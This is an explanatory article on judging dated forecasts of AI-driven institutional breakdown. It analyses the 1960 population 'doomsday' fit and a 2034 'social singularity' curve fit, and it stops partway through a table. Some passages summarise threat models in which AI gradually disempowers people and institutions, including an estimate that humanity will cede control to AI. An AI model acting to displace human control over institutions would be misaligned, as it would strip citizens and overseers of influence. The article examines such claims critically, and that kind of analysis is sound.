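# Forecasts that AI will bring sudden institutional breakdown by a set date, and how to evaluate them

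## What a dated forecast of institutional breakdown claims

A dated forecast of institutional breakdown claims that an institution such as a government, a banking system or an electoral system will suddenly stop working at or before a stated time. Many recent forecasts of this kind name artificial intelligence (AI) as the cause, with breakdown predicted for the 2024 elections or for 2027, 2028 or 2034. Two earlier forecasts belong with them because they also put a date on a rupture in society: a 1960 calculation that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, and a 2010 warning of political unrest around 2020.

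Every dated forecast of institutional breakdown includes an event and a time, and most also include a cause. People argue mostly about the cause, but whether the forecast came true depends on the event and the time. A forecaster can define either so vaguely that no outcome would count as a miss.

### What counts as breakdown

Sociologists apply the word "institution" to social forms that outlast the people in them, such as governments, universities, hospitals, legal systems and even languages. Anthony Giddens defines institutions as "the more enduring features of social life" (quoted in Seumas Miller's *Social Institutions*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A narrower definition works better for judging forecasts. An institution is a lasting set of rules and organisations that people rely on, such as a court system, a central bank, a state or an electoral system. Institutional breakdown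 is a sudden loss of its ability to do its basic work.

An institution can break down while its visible parts remain. Miller distinguishes the judges who make up the US Supreme Court from the public acceptance that keeps the court in existence. If the public stopped accepting the court, it could stop functioning with every judge still in office.

A forecast of breakdown can be checked only if an outsider can observe the breakdown and date it. The easiest case is a court annulling a national election, since the ruling is dated. A payments system stopping is nearly as easy to check if the forecaster specifies how much of it must stop and for how long, for instance that banks settle no transfers with one another for a full working day. A state losing control of its territory is harder to check. *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*, by the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng, describes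 state failure as the collapse of a central government's authority to impose order, and two careful people could disagree about whether that description fits a particular country.

*State Failure Problem Set* (Marshall, Gurr and Harff, 2019) is the codebook for a dataset of political crises since 1955. The dataset includes a revolutionary or ethnic war only if each side mobilised at least 1,000 people and the conflict killed at least 1,000, with more than 100 deaths in at least one year. A scale from 0 to 4 measures how much of the country the fighting affects, where 4 means more than half.

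A rule of this sort, fixed before the event, is a resolution criterion, and its wording can decide whether a forecast counts as correct. Marshall and colleagues exclude most of the mass movements that brought down Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 and 1990 from their list of revolutionary wars, because neither side used much violence. Under that rule, a forecast of "revolutionary war in Czechoslovakia by 1990" would have been wrong, even though a forecast that "the communist government will fall" would have been right.

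Breakdown differs from slow erosion in its speed. An example is a court system that suddenly stops hearing cases, rather than one whose backlog grows for twenty years. A forecaster of breakdown therefore also has to say how quickly an institution must fail to count as having broken down.

### Why AI might damage institutions

Two of the fullest arguments that AI endangers institutions are mainly about erosion. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the legal scholars Hartzog and Silbey (2025) discuss the rule of law, universities, the press and democratic life, and call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They argue that staff who hand skilled tasks to a machine lose the skill, which reduces the institution's expertise. Automating a decision also removes chances for somebody to object. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not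 reporting a missile alert that turned out to be a system error. An AI system, they say, has nothing at stake and no motive to defy a hierarchy. They also argue that people who work through AI deal less with one another, so they lose the mutual respect and the practice in handling disagreement that an institution needs to adapt.

Hartzog and Silbey's evidence shows strain more than failure, because it describes faults inside organisations that still operate. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration reported that the agency's AI tool, Elsa, made up studies. In a survey about "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it, 42% of recipients came to see the colleague who sent it as less trustworthy.

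Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, asked in a reply what they were comparing AI with. In the abstract, reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he argues that real courts and universities already fall well short of the ideal versions that AI supposedly ruins. Paul Horwitz, reviewing both pieces for the legal-scholarship site Jotwell in April 2026, found the objection somewhat beside the point, but suggested that AI might be speeding up damage already under way. The baseline matters a good deal for a dated forecast, because if a university system was going to fail in 2035 anyway, its failure then would match the forecast without being evidence that AI caused it.

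*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because institutions depend on them. A state needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and staff the army and police, which gives its rulers a reason to educate them and take some notice of what they want. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and ran most of the policing, every government would be in that position.

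This can happen without anyone planning it. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that drop it, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Remedies can also backfire. A government that supports people who have lost their jobs to AI gains economic leverage over them just as it stops needing their taxes.

This might involve no breakdown at all by the definition above. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible state with less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient public services, in which citizens have lost any real influence over it. Such a state would still do its basic work, but it would no longer be under pressure to do what its citizens want.

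A forecast that moves from erosion to breakdown also assumes that slow damage ends in sudden failure. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, expects small harms to weaken society until a triggering event brings irreversible collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes the same pathway. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people in both Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's scenarios hardly resist, and that every feedback makes matters worse. If people do resist, a long period of gradual change could end in an eruption of unrest that seems sudden, or people could force limits on AI and halt the process.

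If the premise is right, years of normal service are hard to interpret, because one would see them whether or not a sudden failure was coming.

Neither argument alone gives a date. Hartzog and Silbey argue that the more an institution uses AI, the less durable it becomes, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a direction of change. Estimating a year from either argument would require knowing how fast organisations are adopting AI, how much damage a given amount of use does, and how much damage the institution can withstand. Suppose damage builds up steadily and the best guess puts failure ten years away. If damage actually builds up at half the assumed rate, failure is twenty years away; at double the rate, it is five years away. Kulveit and colleagues list the critical thresholds among the questions that still need research. Hartzog and Silbey write that deploying AI gives an institution "a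 half-life", but they don't say how long it is.

### The forms a date can take

Forecasters express time in several ways, and each exposes them to a different risk of being wrong.

| Form | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Day | "on 1 March 2030" | The day passes without the event |
| Year | "in 2030" | The year ends without the event, or the event comes earlier |
| Deadline | "by the end of 2030" | The deadline passes without the event |
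| Interval | "between 2030 and 2040" | The interval ends without the event, or the event comes before it |
| Probability distribution | "10% by 2030, 50% by 2045" | No single outcome, unless the forecaster gave that outcome a probability of zero |
| Scenario with dates but no probability | A story in which the banks close in March 2030 | Nothing, strictly: events can depart from the story, but its author never said how likely it was |

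A forecast that names a day looks the most rigorous of these and is the easiest to refute, but it can be more precise than any record that could confirm it. Marshall and colleagues, for example, date the start of a war only to the month. When their sources don't give a month, they estimate the season and enter January, April, July or October. A deadline such as "by 2030" is ambiguous by a year unless the forecaster says whether it means before 2030 begins or before it ends.

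A forecast stated as a probability is more honest about uncertainty but harder to prove wrong. The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote in 2024 that there was a 50% chance of humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Critch put 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050. If people are still alive in 2051, that will count against the estimate without refuting it, because Critch gave other outcomes a 60% chance. Scoring rules can assess a forecaster over many forecasts, since events given a 40% chance should happen about four times in ten.

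A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future. Its dates may serve only to keep the events in order. Adding detail makes the story more vivid but can only lower the chance that all of it comes true. If a story has ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%. Readers can check a scenario's intermediate predictions, which are the events that should already have happened if the scenario has been accurate so far.

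Forecasts about institutions can also affect whether they come true, because the people who run and use institutions can read them. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. A warning can also lead people to prevent what it predicts, and a forecaster whose date has passed without a breakdown may claim that this happened. The claim is worth considering if someone can show who acted on the warning and what they changed. Without that evidence, the same claim could excuse any failed forecast.

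### What a yearly risk adds up to

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. Suppose a state has a 1% chance of breaking down each year. Its chance of getting through one year is 0.99, and its chance of getting through ten is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.904. The chance of breakdown within the ten years is therefore

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, or about 9.6%.

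Over fifty years, the same 1% yearly risk compounds to about 39.5%. A small yearly risk can therefore make breakdown quite likely over a lifetime and still leave any particular decade probably safe. Forecasters usually take their first estimate of the hazard from a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in comparable cases.

If the hazard is constant, no year stands out from the years around it. At 1% a year, the chance that breakdown comes in exactly the tenth year is 0.99⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.9%, slightly less than the chance for the first year. So anyone who confidently predicts breakdown "in 2030" must think the hazard is far higher in 2030 than in the years around it, and should explain why. A forecast of breakdown by a deadline doesn't require such a jump. A constant hazard of about 6.7% a year gives even odds of breakdown within ten years, which is also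 what a "half-life" of ten years would mean.

### Growth curves that produce a date

A forecaster might single out a year because a growth curve reaches infinity in that year. A quantity that grows exponentially increases by the same percentage each year, so its doubling time stays constant and it remains finite at every date. A forecaster who wants a date from an exponential curve therefore has to choose a threshold and defend the choice.

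In hyperbolic growth the growth rate itself rises with the quantity. In the simplest case the rate is proportional to the quantity, so when the quantity has doubled it is growing twice as fast in percentage terms, and the next doubling takes half as long. Here both quantities start at 1 and take ten years over their first doubling:

| Growth | Exponential: years for this doubling | Exponential: total years | Hyperbolic: years for this doubling | Hyperbolic: total years |
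|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 to 4 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 to 8 | 10 | 30 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| 8 to 16 | 10 | 40 | 1.25 | 18.75 |
| 16 to 32 | 10 | 50 | 0.625 | 19.375 |
| All further doublings | 10 each | no limit | half as long each time | approaches 20 |

In the hyperbolic column, successive doublings take 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 years and so on. These times never add up to more than 20 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. After t years, the exponential quantity is 2^(t/10) and the hyperbolic one is 20/(20 − t). The hyperbolic formula has no value at t = 20, because the denominator is zero. Mathematicians call that point a finite-time singularity.

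No population, economy or computer becomes infinite, so the real quantity must leave the curve before the singularity. The equation doesn't show whether it will level off gently or crash. It is also hard to tell early on which kind of curve the data follow, because the two quantities in the table never differ by more than about 6% during the first ten years. Two analysts with slightly noisy data from that decade could each fit a different curve reasonably well, and only one of those curves would give a date for the end of growth.

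## The 1960 forecast that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) used a hyperbolic curve to calculate that world population would "approach infinity" on 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. They published the forecast in *Science* as *Doomsday*. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois, where Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot worked with him. The day has since passed. A month beforehand, DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, put the population at around 8.3 billion.

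### How the equation produces a date

Von Foerster and his co-authors started from the simplest account of a population. If N is the number of people and a is the growth per head (births minus deaths, per person per year), then N changes at the rate

dN/dt = aN.

If a is constant, N grows exponentially. Biologists often assume that a falls as N rises, because members of a crowded population compete for food and are easier for predators to find. The population then levels off, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes.

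The paper's new assumption was that people differ from fruit flies because they can communicate. Creatures that can't coordinate compete with one another. People can form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then form more effective coalitions and live better, so growth per head would rise with N:

a = a₀N^(1/k),

where a₀ and k are constants that have to come from data. Putting this into the first equation gives

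dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

The easiest way to solve this is to look at N^(−1/k), a quantity that shrinks as N grows. Its rate of change works out as −a₀/k, which is constant, so it falls in a straight line and must reach zero at some date t₀. When it is zero, N is infinite. Rearranging gives the formula

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k.

The authors called t₀ "doomsday". Growth per head under this formula is k/(t₀ − t), so it climbs without limit as the date approaches. When k is close to 1, the population always doubles in about half the time remaining. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the next doubling would take about 34 years. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the doubling time as five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. No human population can grow that fast, since even doubling in nine months would require every woman and girl alive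 to bear twins, with nobody dying.

### The fit and its margin of error

The paper uses 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to repeat another. It estimates the three constants by least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest total squared error.

| Constant | Estimate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| t₀ | 2026.87 ± 5.50 | The year in which the population becomes infinite |
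| K | (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ | The population one year before t₀ |
| k | 0.990 ± 0.009 | The shape of the curve; 1 is the simplest hyperbola |

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7% (root mean square), a close fit for two millennia of rough figures.

The exact day was a joke. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The date does match the paper's best estimate of 2026.87, which falls between about 12 and 16 November. But the estimate has a margin of 5.5 years either side, from May 2021 to May 2032, so the day in the title is one of roughly 4,000 in that range. Elsewhere in the paper, the authors say only that they can predict doomsday "within approximately 10 years".

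"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also presents it as reassuring that the forecast extrapolates only 4% beyond the last data point. That is about right in years, since the forecast adds 69 years to nearly two thousand. But the formula fits infinitely many doublings of world population into those 69 years, whereas the population had doubled little more than three times between the time of Christ and 1958.

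### The formula against the actual population

*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), which uses United Nations data, lists the years in which the population reached each successive billion. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) gives a World Bank figure of 8.062 billion for 2023. The table compares these figures with the formula's value at the start of each year. For 1990, 2010 and 2020, the milestones before and after give lower and upper limits for the actual population.

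| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 | 7% too low |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 | 12% too low |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 | 7% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | between 5 and 6 | up to 16% too low |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 | 11% too high |
| 2010 | 10.9 | between 6 and 8.1 | at least 35% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | between 6 and 8.1 | more than 3 times the actual figure |
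| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 | nearly 6 times the actual figure |

Judged by these totals, the formula did well for over thirty years. Judged by growth rates, it was in trouble much sooner:

| Period | Yearly growth from the formula | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 to 1974 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1974 to 1987 | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 1987 to 1999 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 1999 to 2023 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

The formula's record of accuracy was partly an accident. Until the early 1970s, the population grew faster than the formula predicted, which left it well above the forecast. Growth then slowed, and the forecast caught up with the actual population around 1993. By then, the formula's growth rate was already about twice the real one.

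This probably explains why commentators disagree about when the forecast failed. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it started to become less accurate around 1993. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) dates the end of its close match with actual population to the late 1970s.

The forecast's most useful intermediate prediction was that growth per head would keep rising as the population rose. Johansen and Sornette date the peak in growth per head, 2.1% a year, to 1970. After that, it fell while the population kept rising, which anyone comparing growth rates in the 1990s could have seen. By 2010, 16 years before the forecast date, the predicted total population was also wrong, by at least five times the typical 7% deviation.

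The forecast's interval for t₀ runs until May 2032, but the forecast still fails. With t₀ at the end of that interval and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives about 33 billion people for November 2026, four times the real number.

### Why growth slowed

People had fewer children. According to TechSpot, the link between population size and growth began to weaken in the mid-1960s. By the 1980s, fertility in developed countries had fallen below replacement, the level that keeps a population steady in the long run, and the shift to smaller families was speeding up in the developing world.

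The equation could not represent this because it combined births and deaths in a single number and tied that number to population size. The forecasters expected technology to keep feeding people for at least three more generations, and DeGeurin notes that it mostly has so far. But a society that is good at spreading medicine can also spread schooling and contraception. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, suggest that rising education may be why growth changed around 1970.

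A reader pointed out this gap immediately, in a letter that von Foerster received in November 1960. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) describes the writer as a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who was pregnant again in middle age. She wrote that the problem of overpopulation "would soon be regulated" if women could have only the children they wanted. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

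Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster never allowed for people choosing smaller families. This criticism is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. Von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that this would mean roughly halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family, and they expected it to be extraordinarily difficult. They considered falling births as a policy that somebody would have to impose, but left them out of the forecast.

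MacEachern records coverage of the paper around the world and a run of *Pogo* comic strips about it, so its warning could have helped slow population growth. But if the link between growth and population size began to weaken in the mid-1960s, the warning had only about five years to influence how many children people had across the world.

### Whether the authors meant it

In autumn 2026, *Science* published Javier Birchenall's *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, which revisits the 1960 paper. According to Rocha's *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), Birchenall credits the 1960 model with a real innovation and some successful predictions before it finally failed. TechSpot's report, which links to Birchenall's article, adds that conventional demographers repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s, when the hyperbolic model did better.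 It also says that adding UN figures up to 2023 weakens the historical link between large populations and fast growth. The recent figures cover a small part of the record, but they strongly affect the result because they include the largest populations. TechSpot draws a lesson for forecasts of runaway AI progress, which also depend on how long the conditions behind today's growth will last.

Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, thinks this approach takes a joke literally. Rocha says von Foerster never expected a doomsday in 2026, but wanted to show that past data are a poor guide to a system that adapts and regulates itself, and to push people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did.

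Much of the paper supports Rocha. Von Foerster and his co-authors ran their formula backwards for fun and found that the population would have been a single "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers then put the age of the universe at 24 billion years. They also remarked that emigration into space could relieve the pressure as long as the emigrants got no permit to return. MacEachern reports that an earlier version in von Foerster's papers had humanity "choke" to death, which the authors later changed to the funnier "be squeezed".

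However, von Foerster wrote spirited defences of the paper in *Science* and never admitted in them to joking. He drafted a withering reply to one letter before learning, at the last moment, that the letter was a joke. MacEachern thinks the authors didn't believe humanity would end on that date, but doesn't claim that the archive settles what they intended. It seems most likely that they meant the warning about growth seriously and included the date for dramatic effect.

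The forecast's wording matters more for scoring it than the motive does. The paper's subtitle states that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown". That condition makes the claim close to pure arithmetic, and growth after 1970 didn't meet it. Within about two weeks, Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) had repeated the date but left out the condition.

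### Later fits and later dates

Other researchers have refitted the curve with newer data and found different dates. Johansen and Sornette used population figures up to 1998 and found that many combinations of constants fitted almost equally well. Curves with the singularity fixed at 2030, 2040 or 2050 all matched the recent acceleration. When they let the date vary freely in a simple formula, the best fit was 2078. They then added oscillations that speed up towards the critical date, hoping to estimate it more precisely. Their main estimate for both population and the world economy is 2052 ± 10.

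They also changed what the date means. They read the singularity as a sign of an abrupt change to a new regime, which may already have begun when growth peaked in 1970. This reading is more sensible than a forecast of infinite population, but it is much harder to check, because almost any large change in the middle of the century could count as the predicted one.

Yakovenko's analysis, which uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, finds hyperbolic growth only between about 1700 and 2000. Extending that curve would make the population infinite in 2030, close to the 2026 date forecast in 1960. Because growth has since fallen below the hyperbola, Yakovenko instead forecasts a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a decline. That peak already looks doubtful, since the population reported in October 2026 was 8.3 billion. The reported figure links to UN data, however, while Yakovenko fitted the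 World Bank's numbers, which run slightly lower.

Zaccone and Trachenko use a different equation and put the explosion "as early as 2053" if growth had continued as it did before 1970. They also calculate that the population could halve by 2064 if the Earth can support only two billion people and that limit takes effect today. Their dates depend heavily on the growth pattern they assume.

A short calculation shows why the date keeps moving. When k is 1, 1/N falls in a straight line, so two population figures are enough to draw the line and see when it reaches zero. If the population goes from N₁ to N₂, the wait after the second figure is the number of years between them multiplied by N₁/(N₂ − N₁). The population reached 2 billion in 1927 and 3 billion in 1960, for example, so the wait was 33 × 2/1 = 66 years, which gives 2026. Repeating this with Johansen and Sornette's milestones and the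 2023 figure gives:

| Population figures used | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|
| 0.3 billion around year 0, 0.6 billion around 1600 | 3200 |
| 0.6 billion around 1600, 1 billion in 1804 | 2110 |
| 1 billion in 1804, 2 billion in 1927 | 2050 |
| 2 billion in 1927, 3 billion in 1960 | 2026 |
| 3 billion in 1960, 4 billion in 1974 | 2016 |
| 4 billion in 1974, 5 billion in 1987 | 2039 |
| 5 billion in 1987, 6 billion in 1999 | 2059 |
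| 6 billion in 1999, 8.06 billion in 2023 | 2093 |

The predicted date moved earlier until the 1970s and has moved later ever since, whereas it would be about the same in every row if one hyperbola described the whole history. Between 1974 and 2023 it moved 77 years later while only 49 years passed, so somebody updating the forecast would have found doomsday further away each time.

A date fitted to all the data shifts less than a crude estimate from two points, but it has the same weakness. The 1960 interval ends in 2032 and Johansen and Sornette's begins in 2042, so they don't overlap. A margin such as ± 5.5 years measures how precisely the data determine the date if the curve is right. It leaves out the chance that the curve is wrong, which was by far the larger risk here.

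### Whether Charlemagne could have made the forecast

Von Foerster and colleagues gave one argument that their date was stable. They wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, if each had had the equation and the population evidence available at the time. They said this took "only simple calculations" but didn't show them.

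Later reconstructions of past population don't support the claim. Yakovenko's curve for the period before 1700 points to a singularity in 3130, about 1,100 years after the 2026 date, and it uses nine centuries of data that Charlemagne couldn't have had. The two-point method gives 3200 for Elizabeth, who died in 1603. For Napoleon, who became emperor in 1804, it gives 2110, an error of 83 years rather than 30. The 1960 paper used different estimates, and figures for early populations are uncertain enough to shift these results substantially, but a gap of more than a thousand years is hard to explain by errors in the data. Yakovenko finds that the speed of growth roughly quadrupled around 1700, which nobody could have predicted from the population figures of 800 or 1600, and attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

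The thought experiment also assumes that each ruler has the equation. Von Foerster and colleagues chose a hyperbola knowing how the population had grown up to 1958, and it fitted that growth well. Someone in 800 would have seen centuries in which growth and decline roughly cancelled out, and would have had little reason to choose a curve that runs to infinity. The errors of 300, 110 and 30 years are measured from the von Foerster group's estimate of 2027, so if Charlemagne had predicted that year exactly, his error would be counted as zero even though his forecast was as wrong as theirs.

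## The 2034 date for a "social singularity"

In the February 2026 essay *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Cam Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to data about AI, much as von Foerster and colleagues had done for world population, and got a date of Tuesday 18 July 2034. Pedersen calls this a "social singularity", the time "when humans lose the ability to make coherent collective decisions about machines".

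The essay is partly a joke. It has memes and a countdown clock, and Pedersen writes early on, "I am aware this is unhinged." But Pedersen explains the data, the curve and the rule for choosing the date, and admits many of the argument's weaknesses, so readers can still test it.

### Five series, one of which sets the date

Pedersen started with five measures of progress in AI:

| Series | What it tracks | Does the fit peak at a finite date? |
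|---|---|---|
| MMLU scores | Language models' marks on a broad multiple-choice exam | No |
| Tokens per dollar | How much text (in word fragments called tokens) a dollar buys from a model | No |
| Release intervals | The time between notable new models | No |
| arXiv papers on "emergent" behaviour | The number posted in the previous 12 months | Yes |
| Copilot's share of code | The fraction of code that AI writes | No (only two data points) |

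arXiv is a server where researchers post papers before peer review. "Emergent" behaviours are abilities that turn up in AI models without anyone having designed them in.

The curve for each series is

y = k/(tₛ − t) + c,

where t is the date, tₛ is the singularity, k sets the scale and c moves the whole curve up or down. Pedersen ran a grid search, which means trying many values of tₛ in turn. For each one, the program found the best k and c and calculated R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for.

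Pedersen let a series affect the date only if its R² rose to a peak at some finite date and then fell, because choosing the date that best fits all five series together always gives the last date in the search range. Only the arXiv count had such a peak. Removing it moves the date to the edge of the search range, while removing any of the other four changes nothing. When a reader pointed out that three of the MMLU scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond.

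### Why a straight line has no date

A hyperbola is almost straight when it is far from its singularity, so a distant singularity can always imitate a line. Suppose a series rises by one unit a year for four years. A hyperbola that starts and ends on that line will sag below it in the middle, and the sag shrinks as the singularity moves away:

| Singularity, in years after the data begin | Sag at the midpoint, as a share of the total rise |
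|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5% |
| 20 | 5.6% |
| 50 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

Each later date fits better than the one before, so the program returns the latest date it is allowed to try. For example, a search that stops at 2100 puts the "singularity" in 2100. Pedersen was right to discard such dates.

Two of the rejected series, MMLU scores and Copilot's share of code, could never have headed for infinity because they are percentages, which stop at 100. For tokens per dollar, Pedersen took logarithms before fitting, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. A straight line there means that the amount of text a dollar buys was growing very fast, by a roughly steady percentage. Pedersen concludes that machines are improving "at a constant rate" while people get excited about them at an accelerating rate, but much of that contrast comes from the scales used.

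### What a peak can detect

The peak rule removes straight lines, but exponential growth passes it easily. Take a count that doubles every two years, with readings of 100, 200 and 400 in years 0, 2 and 4. It will never become infinite. Yet the curve

y = 2,400/(8 − t) − 200

goes exactly through all three points and reaches infinity in year 8. In year 6 the count is 800, against the hyperbola's 1,000. Refitting the curve to the latest three readings moves the singularity to year 10, and it stays four years ahead however often somebody repeats the exercise.

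The peak shows that the arXiv count was curving upwards, but not that it was heading for infinity. The essay compares hyperbolas with straight lines but describes no comparison with an exponential. Pedersen had ruled out exponentials at the start because they never produce a singularity, but that reasoning assumes the disputed claim that a singularity is coming.

A count of papers could also follow either of two other curves. One, included in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. The same paper warns that a result can depend mostly on the formula assumed. The second curve rises exponentially and then levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits it to data on the length of the tasks AI models can complete.

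Pedersen expects hyperbolic growth because better AI produces better research tools, which produce better AI. That would explain accelerating capability, but by Pedersen's own account the capability series follow straight lines. The essay gives no comparable reason for papers about emergence to keep multiplying at an increasing rate.

### What the confidence interval leaves out

Pedersen got a 95% confidence interval by moving the date earlier and later until the fit became significantly worse. Like the margin on the 1960 date, this interval is valid only if the curve is right. It also doesn't account for how Pedersen chose the five series ("I used five because five fits in a table"), or for the date coming from the only series that worked.

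That last choice matters because random noise bends a straight, rising series slightly upwards about half the time, and any upward bend gives it a peak at some finite date, often a very distant one. With five independent series of this sort, the chance of at least one peak is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Pedersen describes the arXiv peak as clear, so the acceleration was probably real. But the interval is calculated as if Pedersen had picked the arXiv count before looking at any of the fits.

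According to *Valid post-selection inference* (2013), which deals with regression, an analysis whose model was chosen by searching the data has "none of the guarantees" that standard theory gives to a model fixed beforehand. The paper proposes widening the intervals enough to cover every model the search could have picked. An interval widened to cover all five of Pedersen's series would have no upper limit, because the other four never reach a best date.

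Even someone who knew the right curve would struggle to date its singularity. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, studied the curves with accelerating oscillations that some physicists use to predict stock market crashes. They generated 1,000 artificial series from such a curve, added realistic market noise, and tried to estimate the crash date from each. The average of all 1,000 estimates settled on the right date about 60 trading days ahead. Estimates from single series were much less accurate. Their standard deviation was about half the time remaining, so the 95% range ran from the present day to a date twice as far away as the true one.

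The date is imprecise because changing it barely affects the fit as long as the other constants change with it. When Brée and colleagues dropped the oscillations and fitted simpler curves to real prices, they found the date slightly less precise still. If the same proportions held for Pedersen's fit, the range in February 2026 would have run from that month to late 2042. This is only a rough guide, since a count of papers may well be less noisy than a stock index, but it suggests that the fit is not precise enough to pick out a particular Tuesday.

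### From papers to institutions

Pedersen treats 2034 as the point where the trend can't continue, and doesn't expect the number of papers to become infinite. After that point, either the count levels off or something happens that the model can't represent. Johansen and Sornette interpret their population singularity in much the same way.

Concluding from there that collective decision-making will fail requires two more assumptions. One is that the number of papers about emergence measures how fast AI is surprising people in general. The other is that, past some level of surprise, institutions can no longer make coherent decisions. Pedersen tests neither. Researchers write these papers, and a parliament can pass a law on AI without reading them. More research on unexpected behaviour might even help governments by showing regulators what to regulate. The count doesn't measure how courts, ministries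 or voters are functioning, so any of these could keep working or collapse regardless of how fast the count grows.

The number of papers mentioning emergence is also an imperfect measure of researchers' excitement. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that submissions to arXiv's main AI category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled. If the share of AI papers mentioning emergence had stayed constant, their number would still have grown more than sixfold, even with no increase in interest. Some of the increase also comes from papers becoming easier to write. The share of AI papers that deal with emergence would be a better measure, and it can't go to infinity.

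### The evidence of strain in 2026

Pedersen argues that the social disruption has already begun, and cites many examples. Companies announced 1.1 million layoffs in 2025, a level reached only six times since 1993. The European Union delayed the high-risk rules in its AI Act until 2027. The US government revoked its 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, then issued another in December to try to override state laws, while California and Colorado pursued their own policies. Global trust in AI fell to 56%. Ten companies made up 40.7% of the S&P 500 share index, more than at the peak of the dot-com boom.

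Some of this evidence is weaker than it appears. Employers explicitly cited AI for just over 55,000 of the layoffs, about 5% of the total. Pedersen uses the trust figure to show that people lose faith in governments that can't keep up, but it measures trust in AI, and someone who distrusts AI may still trust its regulators. The delayed and conflicting laws are more relevant, but postponing a rule is still a decision, and a legislature can make poor decisions slowly without having broken down.

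The best item on the list is a *Harvard Business Review* finding, cited by Pedersen, that companies were cutting jobs in anticipation of what AI might do. This supports the idea that expectations can disrupt institutions before the technology does.

However, none of the troubles on the list follow from the curve. Pedersen fitted the curve without any figures on layoffs, laws or trust, and the troubles would be the same if the arXiv count had given a date of 2029 or 2060. The essay also describes them as facts about 2026, not predictions for 2034, so it is unclear what is supposed to happen in 2034 that hasn't happened already.

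### What would count before 2034

The claim has no resolution criterion. Pedersen doesn't say whose collective decisions would fail, or how an observer could tell incoherence from ordinary political disagreement. The essay's own examples could provide a partial test. It would be modest evidence against the forecast if the EU's high-risk rules take effect and regulators enforce them, and modest evidence for it if the rules are repeatedly postponed with no new date.

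The paper count gives a sharper check. Once the singularity is fixed at July 2034, the formula determines how fast the yearly rise must grow, whatever the values of k and c. The rise here is one calendar year's papers minus the previous year's. Setting the rise in 2025 to 1, and comparing the hyperbola with an exponential that matches it in 2026, gives:

| Year | Rise on the 2034 hyperbola | Rise on the exponential |
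|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | 1 |
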